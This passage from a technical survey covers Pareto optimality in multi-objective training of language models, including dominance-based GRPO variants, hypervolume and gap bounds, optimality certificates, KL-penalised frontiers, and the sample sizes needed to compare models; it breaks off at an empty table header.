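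Their method, which recommends sequences of exercises to students, measures instead how much one would have to add to every reward of response $j$ for it to match response $i$:

$$I(j, i) = \max_k\,\big(r_k(i) - r_k(j)\big).$$

Response $i$ then gets the fitness $-\sum_{j \ne i} \exp(-I(j,i)/\kappa)$, which is low if other responses nearly match or surpass it. GRPO turns the fitness into an advantage. For a group of A, B and C with $\kappa = 1$, the fitness is −0.92 for A and B and −1.34 for C, so training moves away from C, as it should. But if C scored (0.6, 0.6), which is better than the coin flip, its fitness of −1.10 would still be below the −1.04 of A and B. With $\kappa = 0.1$, C would have the highest fitness. The method doesn't require choosing weights, but $\kappa$ influences which trade-offs the model learns.

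### Training on dominance between responses

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to recover information that an earlier method, GD²PO, discards. GD²PO drops a response from the update if it scores above its group's average on one reward and below on another. Suppose four responses score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.8). The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so GD²PO drops all four, even though the first response dominates the second and the third dominates the fourth.

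GPDPO adds a loss for each pair in which one response dominates the other and GD²PO would drop at least one of them:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_\theta(y^{+}) - u_\theta(y^{-})\big]\Big).$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the average change per token in a response's log-probability since the model wrote it. Minimising the loss makes the dominating response more likely relative to the dominated one. With two rewards, 88% of the dropped responses either dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group.

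The researchers trained Qwen3 models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the length of the model's reasoning. On a benchmark of 597 questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 65.0% correctly with GPDPO and 62.5% with GD²PO, a difference of 15 questions, and its length reward was also higher with GPDPO. When they chose pairs by weighted sum instead of dominance, accuracy fell to 61.8%, so adding more comparisons does not by itself explain the benefit. With a third reward for format, GPDPO was again the most accurate method at both model sizes, but at 4 billion parameters it had the lowest length reward of the four methods and so dominated none of the others.

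Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, apply the idea to tasks where several verifiers check each response. Suppose the responses are programs, each run on three tests. Program A passes the first two, B passes only the third, and C passes only the first. A dominates C, but B neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them.

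Their method, POLPO, maximises the probability of all the rankings that agree with the known comparisons. Each response has a score $s = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a standard model of rankings turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, three complete rankings place the two-pass program above the one that passes only the first test, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_3}},$$

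where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the scores of those two programs. The program that passes only the third test drops out, so POLPO neither rewards nor penalises it.

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a small synthetic task with 60 checks per program. For each target, all five POLPO runs reached a 90% chance of passing every check after about 100,000 sampled programs. When GRPO was rewarded for the fraction of checks passed, one to three of its five runs reached that level, depending on the target, even with 512,000 programs. For one target, GRPO's programs passed 98% of checks on average partway through training but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. In a more realistic test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% of short Python problems with POLPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

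In these tasks, a single program can pass every test, so the objectives don't ultimately conflict, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness often do. If no response in a group dominates another, POLPO learns nothing from the group, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge. This is true of A, B and C, for which GPDPO's extra loss is also zero.

### A larger hypervolume can come from worse models

Hypervolume measures a set, whereas the developer wants to know about one model. Suppose the true frontier is the line $x + y = 1$. A single model at (0.5, 0.5) is Pareto-optimal and covers an area of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Three other models score (0.2, 0.75), (0.475, 0.475) and (0.75, 0.2). Together they cover

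$$0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.275 \times 0.475 + 0.275 \times 0.2 \approx 0.336.$$

The three models have the larger hypervolume because they are spread out, although none is Pareto-optimal. Each model's two scores add up to 0.95, so for each one, some available model scores 0.025 higher on both rewards. None of the three dominates another, so a developer who compared only these three would keep them all.

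Hypervolume can limit a model's shortfall, but only if the developer knows the largest possible value. Let $H(S)$ be the hypervolume of a set $S$ and $H^*$ that of the whole frontier, with $m$ rewards. If no model in $S$ dominates $p$, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(p)^m \le H^* - H(S).$$

This is because a model better than $p$ by $\varepsilon$ on every reward would cover an extra cube with sides of length $\varepsilon$. No model in $S$ covers any of the cube's interior, because a model that did would dominate $p$.

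The bound is weak. In the example, $H^*$ is 0.5, so the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{0.5 - 0.336} \approx 0.41$, while the true gap is 0.025. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the hypervolume would have to come within 0.0025 of the maximum. A set of $n$ models spaced evenly along this frontier falls short of the maximum by $1/(2(n+1))$, so the guarantee would take 199 models, all exactly optimal. The bound also can't be computed for a real language model, because $H^*$ is unknown.

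### How much a dense set of rivals can show

A defender of this view can reply that comparing a model directly with its rivals is more informative than comparing hypervolumes. On the frontier $x + y = 1$, the optimal models that dominate a given model lie on a stretch whose horizontal length is twice that model's gap. If optimal rivals are spaced 0.05 apart horizontally, at least one falls on that stretch whenever the gap is 0.025 or more. Nineteen rivals between the two ends are then enough to show that any model with a gap that large is dominated, including all three in the example.

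The rival models must be close to the frontier as well as numerous. If they fall 0.025 short of it, the same spacing reliably detects only models with a gap of 0.05 or more.

If policies may randomise, the developer can get intermediate trade-offs by choosing at random between trained models, with no further training. For example, neither the model at (1, 0.2) nor the one at (0.6, 0.7) dominates a third at (0.78, 0.44), but choosing between the first two with a fair coin gives an average score of (0.8, 0.45), which does. Comparing a model with mixtures of its rivals can therefore rule out more models than comparing it with each rival separately.

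Adding more closely spaced rivals, or mixing them, doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. Among models on the line $x + y = 0.95$ and their mixtures, none dominates another, yet all are 0.025 short. Models that share a starting network, training data and algorithm could easily share a weakness like this. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the results of the eleven weighted-sum runs, using less than a tenth of the computation. Where it exceeded them, more weighted-sum runs at other weights might not have revealed the shortfall. A few rivals trained by a different method can therefore be better evidence than many more trained in the same way.

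## The view that optimality must be proved by bounding every alternative

No matter how many alternatives a developer trains, a better model may exist that nobody has trained. Some researchers therefore look for an upper bound on how much any policy in the class being considered could improve on the chosen one. If that bound is zero, the chosen policy is optimal.

### Benson's test

The classical way to find such a limit is an auxiliary optimisation problem, which *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019) credits to Benson. For a chosen policy $\pi_0$ and rewards to be maximised, it is

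$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \sum_i \big(J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_0)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi_0) \text{ for every } i.$$

We look for the largest total improvement over $\pi_0$ that makes no objective worse. The maximum is never below zero, because $\pi_0$ itself meets the constraints with a total of zero. A policy dominates $\pi_0$ exactly when it meets the constraints with a positive total, since it is then better on some objective and worse on none. Therefore $\pi_0$ is Pareto-optimal exactly when the maximum is zero, whatever the policy class.

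Suppose a policy always answers C, which scores (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, and the other possible responses are A, which scores (1, 0), and B, which scores (0, 1). If policies may randomise, the largest total gain over C that makes neither objective worse is 0.2, which a fair coin flip between A and B achieves. If policies may not randomise, A and B each make one objective worse, so only C meets the constraints and the largest gain is zero.

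Benson's test also detects policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. The action with value (0.8, 0.2) has a Pareto suboptimality gap of zero, but the test gives 0.5 because another action has value (0.8, 0.7).

### From the gap to a search over weights

The gap counts only the smallest of an alternative's gains, where Benson's test adds them all up. Qiu and colleagues define it as the smallest amount that, added to every objective of a policy, would leave no Pareto-optimal policy strictly ahead on all of them. They prove that this equals

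$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \sup_{\pi'}\; \inf_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the Pareto-optimal policies and $w$ over non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of the gains is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest gain, so this agrees with the earlier definition. It also explains why the gap is zero exactly for weakly Pareto-optimal policies: a positive gap means that some policy is strictly better on every objective.

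Qiu and colleagues argue against using the gap as a training target, because the weights adapt to each alternative and the user cannot choose the trade-off. That objection doesn't apply to a developer who has already chosen a trade-off and only wants to check it.

If the achievable set is convex, as it is when policies may randomise freely, the minimax theorem lets us reverse the order of the two searches:

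$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \min_{w}\,\big[V^*(w) - J_w(\pi)\big], \qquad V^*(w) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J_w(\pi').$$

The expression in brackets is the policy's shortfall from the best weighted sum at weights $w$. Finding $V^*(w)$ is an ordinary single-reward problem. The shortfall is convex in the weights, so a simple search finds its minimum.

Always answering C gives a weighted sum of 0.4 at any weights, while the best weighted sum is the larger of the two weights. The shortfall is 0.3 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.2 at 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.1 at equal weights, where it is smallest. If policies may randomise, the gap equals this smallest shortfall, 0.1. If they may not, the shortfalls are the same but the gap is 0, because neither A nor B beats C on both rewards. Without convexity, the smallest shortfall is only an upper limit on the gap.

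The gap never exceeds the shortfall at any weights, so one set of weights and an upper bound on $V^*(w)$ can prove that a policy is nearly optimal. The bound is hard to establish because it must hold for every policy in the class.

### Proofs that a reader can check

For one prompt and a short list of responses, the proof is easy to write down. Mifrani (2024), in *Multiple objective linear programming over the probability simplex*, gives linear programs that test whether a probability distribution over finitely many options is Pareto-optimal. They search for positive weights at which every response the policy uses has the highest weighted reward. Equal weights work for the coin flip, because they give A and B a weighted reward of 0.5 each and C only 0.4. A policy that ever answers C fails the test, because under any positive weights A or B has a higher weighted reward than C.

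Mifrani's test is slightly too strict because it requires every unused response to score strictly lower, when it should also allow ties. Suppose four responses have scores of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Always giving the third is Pareto-optimal, since no mixture's scores add up to more than 1. But no weights make it better than both of the first two, so the test wrongly rejects it.

Mifrani also proves that if a policy that gives every response some probability is Pareto-optimal, then every other policy is too. A language model that samples from its full distribution is therefore, like $\pi_w$, almost never exactly optimal on the raw rewards, so it is more useful to measure how large its gap is.

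Similar proofs exist for Markov decision processes, in which a system chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. These proofs use Farkas' lemma, by which a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a weighted combination that contradicts itself. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) develops the theory. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts an existing algorithm to return a proof with its answer.

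The algorithm decides whether some policy can reach several goals, each with at least a required probability. If one can, the proof lists how often such a policy is expected to visit each part of the process. If none can, the proof gives weights for the goals and a value for each state, with the initial state's value below the weighted sum of the required probabilities. A reader can check the inequalities without trusting the program that produced them.

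The same kind of proof works for the three responses. Equal weights and the number 0.5 are enough to show that no policy scores 0.55 on both rewards, because no response has a weighted reward above 0.5 and such a policy would need 0.55. This proves that always answering C has a gap below 0.15.

### Exact frontiers of small problems

If a decision process is small and fully known, a computer can find the whole frontier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, do this for processes with discounted rewards. They prove that the corners of the achievable set correspond to deterministic policies, and that the policies at neighbouring corners on the frontier almost always differ in the action taken in just one state.

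The algorithm first finds one frontier policy by solving a weighted-sum problem with positive weights. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state and discards the dominated ones. It computes the convex hull of the remaining objective vectors and keeps the faces around the current policy that belong to the frontier. The corners of those faces give new frontier policies, and the algorithm repeats the search from each of them until no new ones are left to process.

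The two-prompt example shows how this works if we treat each prompt as a state. The responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) on the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 select (1, 0) on both, which averages (1, 0). Switching only the first response gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), while switching only the second gives (0.5, 0.1), which the algorithm discards as dominated. From (0.5, 0.5), switching the second response gives (0, 0.6), and no further frontier policies remain. The frontier consists of the two line segments that join these three points.

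Checking whether one deterministic policy is Pareto-optimal doesn't require computing the whole frontier. By a standard result of dynamic programming, a policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives if no change to its action in a single state raises that sum, provided every state can occur at the start. The policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when there are positive weights for which no such change raises the sum. With five states and five actions, this means comparing the policy with 20 others instead of all 3,124. The comparison has to use weights, because neither A nor B dominates C, yet C is not optimal when policies may randomise.

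Luo and Pappas (2026) prove similar results for long-run average costs in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each action in each state, which turns the problem into a linear program with several objectives. A corner has at most $|X|(|U|-1)$ neighbours on the frontier, where $|X|$ is the number of states and $|U|$ the number of actions.

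A policy on the edge between two neighbouring corners needs to randomise in only one state, and Luo and Pappas give the exact probability. Suppose one corner's policy spends 20% of its time in that state and the other's spends 40%. To get costs halfway between the two, the new policy must take the first policy's action on a third of its visits to that state. Luo and Pappas applied their results to a sensor that must decide when to transmit, and found the exact frontier without solving any decision problems numerically.

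### Bounding what remains undiscovered

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which doesn't need to list the states. IPRO uses a Pareto oracle, a procedure that takes a target vector and searches for a weakly Pareto-optimal policy that is strictly better than the target on every objective. If the oracle succeeds, IPRO rules out everything strictly better than the new policy and discards everything the policy dominates. If it fails, IPRO rules out everything strictly better than the target, up to a tolerance $\tau$.

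The corners of the region not yet ruled out are upper limits on the undiscovered frontier points. At every step, no undiscovered point is further from the nearest known one than

$$\max_{u}\;\min_{v}\; \|u - v\|_\infty,$$

where $u$ ranges over these corners, $v$ over the known points, and the distance is the largest difference on any single objective.

If the only responses are A, B and C and randomising is not allowed, IPRO first maximises each reward separately, which gives A and B. The remaining region reaches up to (1, 1), so the limit is 1. The target (0, 0) then yields C, and the limit falls to 0.4. The next targets are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). The oracle fails on both, so the limit drops to zero. This proves that A, B and C are the whole frontier.

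The number of oracle calls grows quickly with the number of objectives. If every objective runs from 0 to 1 and $\tau = 0.05$, Röpke and colleagues' worst-case formula gives 39 calls for two objectives, 1,141 for three and 723,901 for five. But checking one policy takes only one call, with that policy's own scores as the target. If a reliable oracle fails, the policy's gap is at most $\tau$.

In practice, the oracle is often a neural network in training, which can miss a better policy. Röpke and colleagues therefore let IPRO backtrack when a later policy contradicts the oracle's earlier failure to find a better one, but this corrects the mistake only if IPRO finds such a policy.

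### What survives at the scale of a language model

For a language model, a state is a prompt plus the response so far. Even one prompt leads to far too many states for a computer to try changing the model's behavior in each. The behavior in each state also can't be changed separately, because all the model's responses depend on the same parameters.

Benson's test, the search over weights and a single IPRO call don't require a list of states. But each needs the true maximum of some optimization problem, and with a language model that maximum has to come from a training run, which may not reach it.

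Replacing $V^*(w)$ with the best weighted sum found in training makes the shortfall look smaller than it is. For instance, if the best policy found at equal weights scores 0.4, always answering C appears to have no shortfall, although its true shortfall is 0.1. The computed shortfall is therefore a lower bound on the true one.

A positive lower limit on the gap still shows that the chosen model is not Pareto-optimal. If, for every set of weights, some trained model has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one, then some random mixture of the trained models scores higher than the chosen one on every objective. Apart from sampling error in the scores, this rules out optimality in any policy class that contains such mixtures. A computed gap of zero does not show whether the chosen model is optimal.

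Known maximum rewards give an upper limit on the gap, but it is often uninformative. If the chosen model already passes 98% of a set of safety tests, no alternative can raise the pass rate by more than 0.02, so the gap is at most 0.02 however unhelpful the model is. Benson's test would still detect an alternative that greatly improved helpfulness without reducing safety.

### The shortfall under a KL penalty

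With a KL penalty, nobody has to train the best policy to know what it is. Suppose the developer subtracts the penalty from each objective. As the derivation of $\pi_w$ showed, the weighted sum of these objectives is at most $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_w(x)$, where $Z_w(x)$ is the normalising constant of $\pi_w$. At weights $w$, a policy falls short of this maximum by exactly

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

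The penalised objectives are concave in the policy, so the minimax theorem still applies. The gap on these objectives is the smallest value of this expression over all weights.

The table gives both gaps for four policies, with a reference model that gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Policy | Gap on raw rewards | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.100 | 0.618 |
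| Reference model | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0 | 0.172 |
| $\pi_w$ at equal weights | 0.029 | 0 |

The reference model is almost optimal under the penalty without any training, because at $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty for moving away from it nearly cancels the gain in reward. A small penalised gap therefore shows that the trained model nearly maximises the penalised objective, which may not be what the developer wants.

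### Why the normalising constant is hard to estimate

The developer can easily measure most of the shortfall by sampling responses from the model, scoring them with the reward models and comparing their log-probabilities under the model and the reference model. This gives the policy's penalised weighted sum. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) splits the divergence the same way, into $\log Z$ and a term that can be measured by sampling.

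Computing

$$Z_w(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right)\right]$$

exactly is nearly impossible, as Shi and colleagues point out. One can estimate it by averaging the exponential over samples from the reference model, but rare responses with high rewards may contribute most of the total. Suppose the weighted reward is 1 for one response in a thousand and 0 for the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rare response is worth $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ in the average, and $\beta \log Z$ is 0.31. A sample of 100 responses misses it 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the true value is only 0.003, so missing the rare response hardly matters.

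The estimate is also too low on average, because it is the logarithm of a sample average. This bias makes the chosen policy look closer to the best one than it is, which is the wrong direction of error for a proof.

Sampling from the trained model can work better. For each response, compute

$$u(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Yamashita and colleagues note that any policy is exactly optimal, under the penalty, for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. So $u$ is the difference between the reward the developer chose and the one the model in effect maximises. If, for each prompt, $u$ is the same for every response, the model is $\pi_w$. If $u$ varies slightly between responses, the shortfall is about its variance divided by $2\beta$.

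A few responses can rule out exact optimality. With two rewards, a pair of responses to one prompt usually has equal $u$ at only one set of weights. If these weights differ between two pairs, the model is not $\pi_w$ for any weights, so some policy dominates it on the penalised objectives. Hardly any trained network would pass this test, so the size of the shortfall matters more than whether the model is exactly optimal.

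The variance of $u$ can still miss responses that the model has almost stopped giving. With a uniform reference model, $\beta = 0.5$ and equal weights, the policy that answers C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each has a true shortfall of 0.56. But a small sample will usually contain only C, and the estimated shortfall is then zero.

Zhao and colleagues bound the error from both sides. Ordinary sampling gives, on average, a lower limit on $\log Z$. If one of the samples comes exactly from the target distribution, here $\pi_w$, a similar calculation gives an upper limit. They used such limits to evaluate methods for generating undesirable outputs, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing text.

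If the weighted reward $R$ has a known maximum $R_{\max}$, one can sample exactly from $\pi_w$ by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability $\exp((R - R_{\max})/\beta)$. If every response scores about 0.5 below the maximum, this keeps about one draw in 150 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. A proof that uses these samples is therefore feasible when the penalty is strong, which is also when the penalised and raw frontiers can differ most.

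### A bound computed for real models

The closest practical use of this approach has a single reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimate the highest expected reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence from a base model, so the two objectives are reward and closeness to the base model. They prove that the best penalised policy improves on the base model's expected reward by $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. To estimate this improvement without training, they sample responses from the base model and weight each by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

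They did this for Pythia-1B writing summaries and Zephyr-7B answering risky prompts, with 10,000 responses per prompt. They searched extensively for good training settings for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), then compared the trained models with the estimated frontier. All three methods fell well below the frontier at every divergence tested. Best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier throughout.

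The result for PPO and GRPO is convincing evidence that better policies exist. Sampling error lowers the estimated frontier on average, so a model clearly below the estimate is probably further below the true frontier. DPO is a less fair comparison, because it trains directly on the preference data and doesn't use the reward model. The frontier covers all possible policies, so a model's position below it doesn't show that another network of the same size could do better. Best-of-N also needs up to 10,000 responses per prompt to reach the far end of the frontier.

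The evidence that best-of-N is nearly optimal is weaker when $\beta$ is very small, because the estimate then puts almost all the weight on the best of the 10,000 sampled responses. This is nearly the same calculation as best-of-10,000, so the two would agree even if much better responses existed outside the sample. The estimated divergence also can't exceed $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, so the curve ends there whether or not the true frontier continues. The agreement is stronger evidence at smaller divergences, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt.

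The method would extend to several rewards with little extra work. Each reward model could score the same base-model responses, and those scores would give an estimate of $Z_w$ at every set of weights without generating more responses. The developer could then estimate the penalised gap of a chosen model by searching over the weights. No published study appears to have done this for a language model trained on several rewards.

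## How many samples it takes to tell a frontier model from a dominated one

The objectives that define the frontier are averages over all prompts and all possible responses. Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a language model, so developers estimate them by scoring a sample of responses. When two models are close, the worse one can easily get the higher measured score. The amount of data therefore limits how confidently anyone can claim that one model dominates another, or that it doesn't.

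### Where the error comes from

Suppose a developer draws $n$ prompts at random, samples $k$ responses to each, and has a judge score every response once. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between prompts of the model's average score, $s^2$ the variance between responses to the same prompt, and $q^2$ the variance of the judge's scores when it scores one response repeatedly. The measured average then has variance

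$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{s^2 + q^2}{nk}.$$

Adding prompts reduces all three error terms, but adding responses per prompt leaves the first unchanged. Suppose $\tau^2 = 0.7$ and $s^2 + q^2 = 0.3$. With 2,000 prompts and one response to each, the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.022. Sampling ten responses per prompt lowers it only to 0.019, but using the same total number of responses on 20,000 prompts, one each, lowers it to 0.007. The prompts have to be independent, though, because ten rewordings of one question may provide little more information than the question alone.

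A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so $q^2$ is zero, but a language model acting as judge may give it different scores. Using more prompts averages out this noise but does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Sampling few responses is a bigger problem for training methods that evaluate each prompt separately. Xu and colleagues showed this for GD²PO, the predecessor of their GPDPO. GD²PO drops responses whose rewards conflict, and when they enlarged the group from 4 responses to 64, the decision to keep or drop changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

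The training seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run, adds error to a comparison of two training methods, but not to a check of whether one particular model dominates another, because both networks are already fixed. If a new seed typically shifts a model's true score by 0.05, it takes about 16 runs per method to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 between the methods, even with unlimited prompts. Extra seeds are also useful to a developer checking a single model, since each produces another model that might dominate it.

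### Prompts needed for one comparison

Consider two models whose scores on one objective have a standard deviation of 1, with one response per prompt. The developer accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$. The standard formula for the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2},$$

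where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 6,300 prompts. On a pass-or-fail safety test that both models pass roughly 90% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3, so $\delta$ corresponds to 1.5 percentage points.

The developer can do much better by giving both models the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts one model's score from the other's. If the two scores on a prompt have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

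$$n = \frac{2\,(1-\rho)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 cuts the requirement to about 1,900 prompts. The total number of responses falls from 12,600 to 3,800.

Extra responses per prompt can help more here than when estimating a single model's average. If the correlation between the models' scores comes entirely from shared prompt difficulty, and the remaining variation is random variation between responses, then four responses to each of 470 prompts are as good as one response to each of 1,900. Extra responses help less if the models have different strengths on different prompts, because only new prompts average out that variation.

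### Dominance needs every objective, non-dominance needs one

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, study how to find the Pareto-optimal options among several when each can only be sampled with noise. Their application is choosing between Covid-19 vaccination strategies by several measures of immune response, but the options could equally be trained models. For a chosen model $\pi$ and a rival $\pi'$, they use two quantities:

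$$m = \min_i \big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)\big), \qquad M = \max_i \big(J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi')\big).$$

If $m$ is positive, the rival is better on every objective. If $M$ is positive, the chosen model is ahead on at least one objective, so the rival doesn't dominate it. Although $M = -m$, showing that $m$ is positive can take a very different amount of data from showing that $M$ is positive.

The number of prompts needed to show dominance depends mostly on the rival's smallest lead. If the rival leads by 0.05 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, 1,900 shared prompts give an 80% chance of detecting each lead, but only a 64% chance of detecting both when the errors are independent. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,500 prompts. If one of the leads is only 0.01, it takes about 47,000, however large the other lead is.

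The number of prompts needed to show that a rival doesn't dominate the chosen model depends on the chosen model's largest lead over that rival on any one objective. If the chosen model is less helpful than the rival but more harmless by 0.3, about 50 prompts are enough.

Non-dominance is harder to show when there are more rivals. Suppose there are 20, and the chosen model leads each of them by 0.05 on one of the two objectives. If each lead has an 80% chance of being detected and the comparisons are independent, the chance of detecting all 20 is about 1%. To raise that chance to at least 80%, the developer can limit the risk of missing a lead to 1% per rival, which takes about 5,000 prompts. That figure includes a correction for testing two objectives, which gives two chances of finding a false lead over each rival.

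Having more rivals also makes it easier to reject a good model by mistake. If 20 rivals are all clearly more helpful than the chosen model but slightly less harmless, none dominates it. Yet each has nearly a 2.5% chance of showing a convincing but false lead in harmlessness, and if the comparisons are independent, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. A developer who compares a model with many rivals should therefore require stronger evidence from each comparison.

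### Ties and tolerances

The required number of prompts grows as $1/\delta^2$, so it increases without limit as the difference $\delta$ shrinks to zero. This makes some questions about exact dominance impossible to settle. A rival that is more harmless than the chosen model dominates it if the two are equally helpful, but not if the rival is even slightly less helpful, and any finite sample leaves some differences too small to detect. Near-ties are likely when the candidates are fine-tuned from the same base model with similar weights.

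Kone and colleagues note that exact identification can take a prohibitive number of samples when many options are close to optimal, and they build on an earlier relaxation with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The algorithm must return every Pareto-optimal option, and it may also return any option that would become Pareto-optimal if its score on every objective rose by $\varepsilon$. Sampling can therefore stop before it is clear whether these near-optimal options are Pareto-optimal. Their algorithm also saves samples by focusing on the options it is still uncertain about.

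A developer with one model can make the corresponding claim that no rival beats it by more than $\varepsilon$ on every objective. To support this claim, the developer has to find one objective for each rival on which the rival's lead is below $\varepsilon$. If the two models are exactly tied on that objective and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 1,900 shared prompts again give an 80% chance of success. The developer still can't reliably classify a rival whose smallest lead is exactly $\varepsilon$, but a mistake there does little harm if the developer chose $\varepsilon$ sensibly.

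The tolerance should be a difference that users would notice. It may need to vary between objectives because reward models have different scales, and the definition used by Kone and colleagues allows this.

### Lucky models on the measured frontier

A developer who scores many models and keeps the undominated ones is partly selecting for luck. For example, suppose 20 models have identical true scores, and the developer measures each on its own 400 prompts, with a standard error of 0.05. The model that scores highest on helpfulness will on average appear 0.09 better than it is. With 100 models, the exaggeration rises to about 0.13.

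The same thing happens all along the frontier. For any weights $w$, let $\hat J_w(\pi)$ be the measured weighted sum of a model, which is correct on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat J_w(\pi)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} J_w(\pi),$$

because the maximum of noisy values is on average at least as high as the highest true value. In every direction, then, the measured frontier tends to lie beyond the best that the candidates can really do. The excess tends to grow with the number of candidates, so a method that gets eleven points on a plot has an advantage over one that gets four.

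A developer can avoid selection bias by choosing models on one set of prompts and scoring the chosen ones again on fresh prompts. The errors in the new scores are independent of the choice, so the new averages are unbiased. If some of the chosen models turn out to dominate others, the developer should report this instead of selecting again on the same data. A truly optimal model can also look dominated in the first round by chance and be dropped, so it is safer to carry forward every model within a tolerance of the measured frontier. If the developer searched through many rivals to find one that seems to dominate the chosen model, that rival also needs to be scored on fresh prompts.

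Tuning a method's settings is the same kind of selection. When testing MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues tuned two of the rival methods on one part of the test data and kept a separate part for evaluation. They also left out a step of Bone Soups, a method that merges specialised models, because the published code tunes that step on validation data that overlaps with the training data.

### Undominated by chance

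A model can also be undominated simply because there are many objectives. Suppose $n$ models have scores that are independent across models and across objectives, with no ties, so that the scores reflect no general quality at all. Rank the models from best to worst on one objective. Only a model with a higher rank can dominate a given model. With two objectives, the model in place $k$ is therefore undominated if it has the best score of the first $k$ on the other objective, which has probability $1/k$. The expected number of undominated models is

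$$A_2(n) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n.$$

With three objectives, the model in place $k$ has to be undominated among the first $k$ on the other two, and each of those $k$ models is equally likely to be. The chance is $A_2(k)/k$. The argument continues in the same way for any number of objectives $d$:

$$A_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{A_{d-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad A_1(n) = 1.$$

The classical source for this count is a 1978 article by Bentley, Kung and colleagues, *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications*. For 20 models it gives:

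| Objectives | Expected number undominated | Chance for any one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11.0 | 55% |
| 5 | 14.2 | 71% |

With five objectives, a model with random scores is more likely than not to be undominated in a comparison with 19 others. Conflict between the objectives makes this even more likely. If harmlessness ranked the models in exactly the opposite order to helpfulness, all 20 would be undominated. When the objectives are positively correlated, fewer models are undominated by chance, so being undominated is more informative.

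The formula also applies when models differ only by measurement noise. If 20 models are equally good on two objectives and the errors are independent, about 16 of them will look dominated. This may be relevant to the experiment in which MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at all eleven weight settings. If the true scores had been equal and the errors independent, noise alone would have made about eight of the eleven settings look dominated.

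### What lies behind published frontiers

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers measure trade-offs between rewards for language models. The table lists their main experiments by method.

| Method | Trade-offs per method | Test prompts | Training runs or seeds | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
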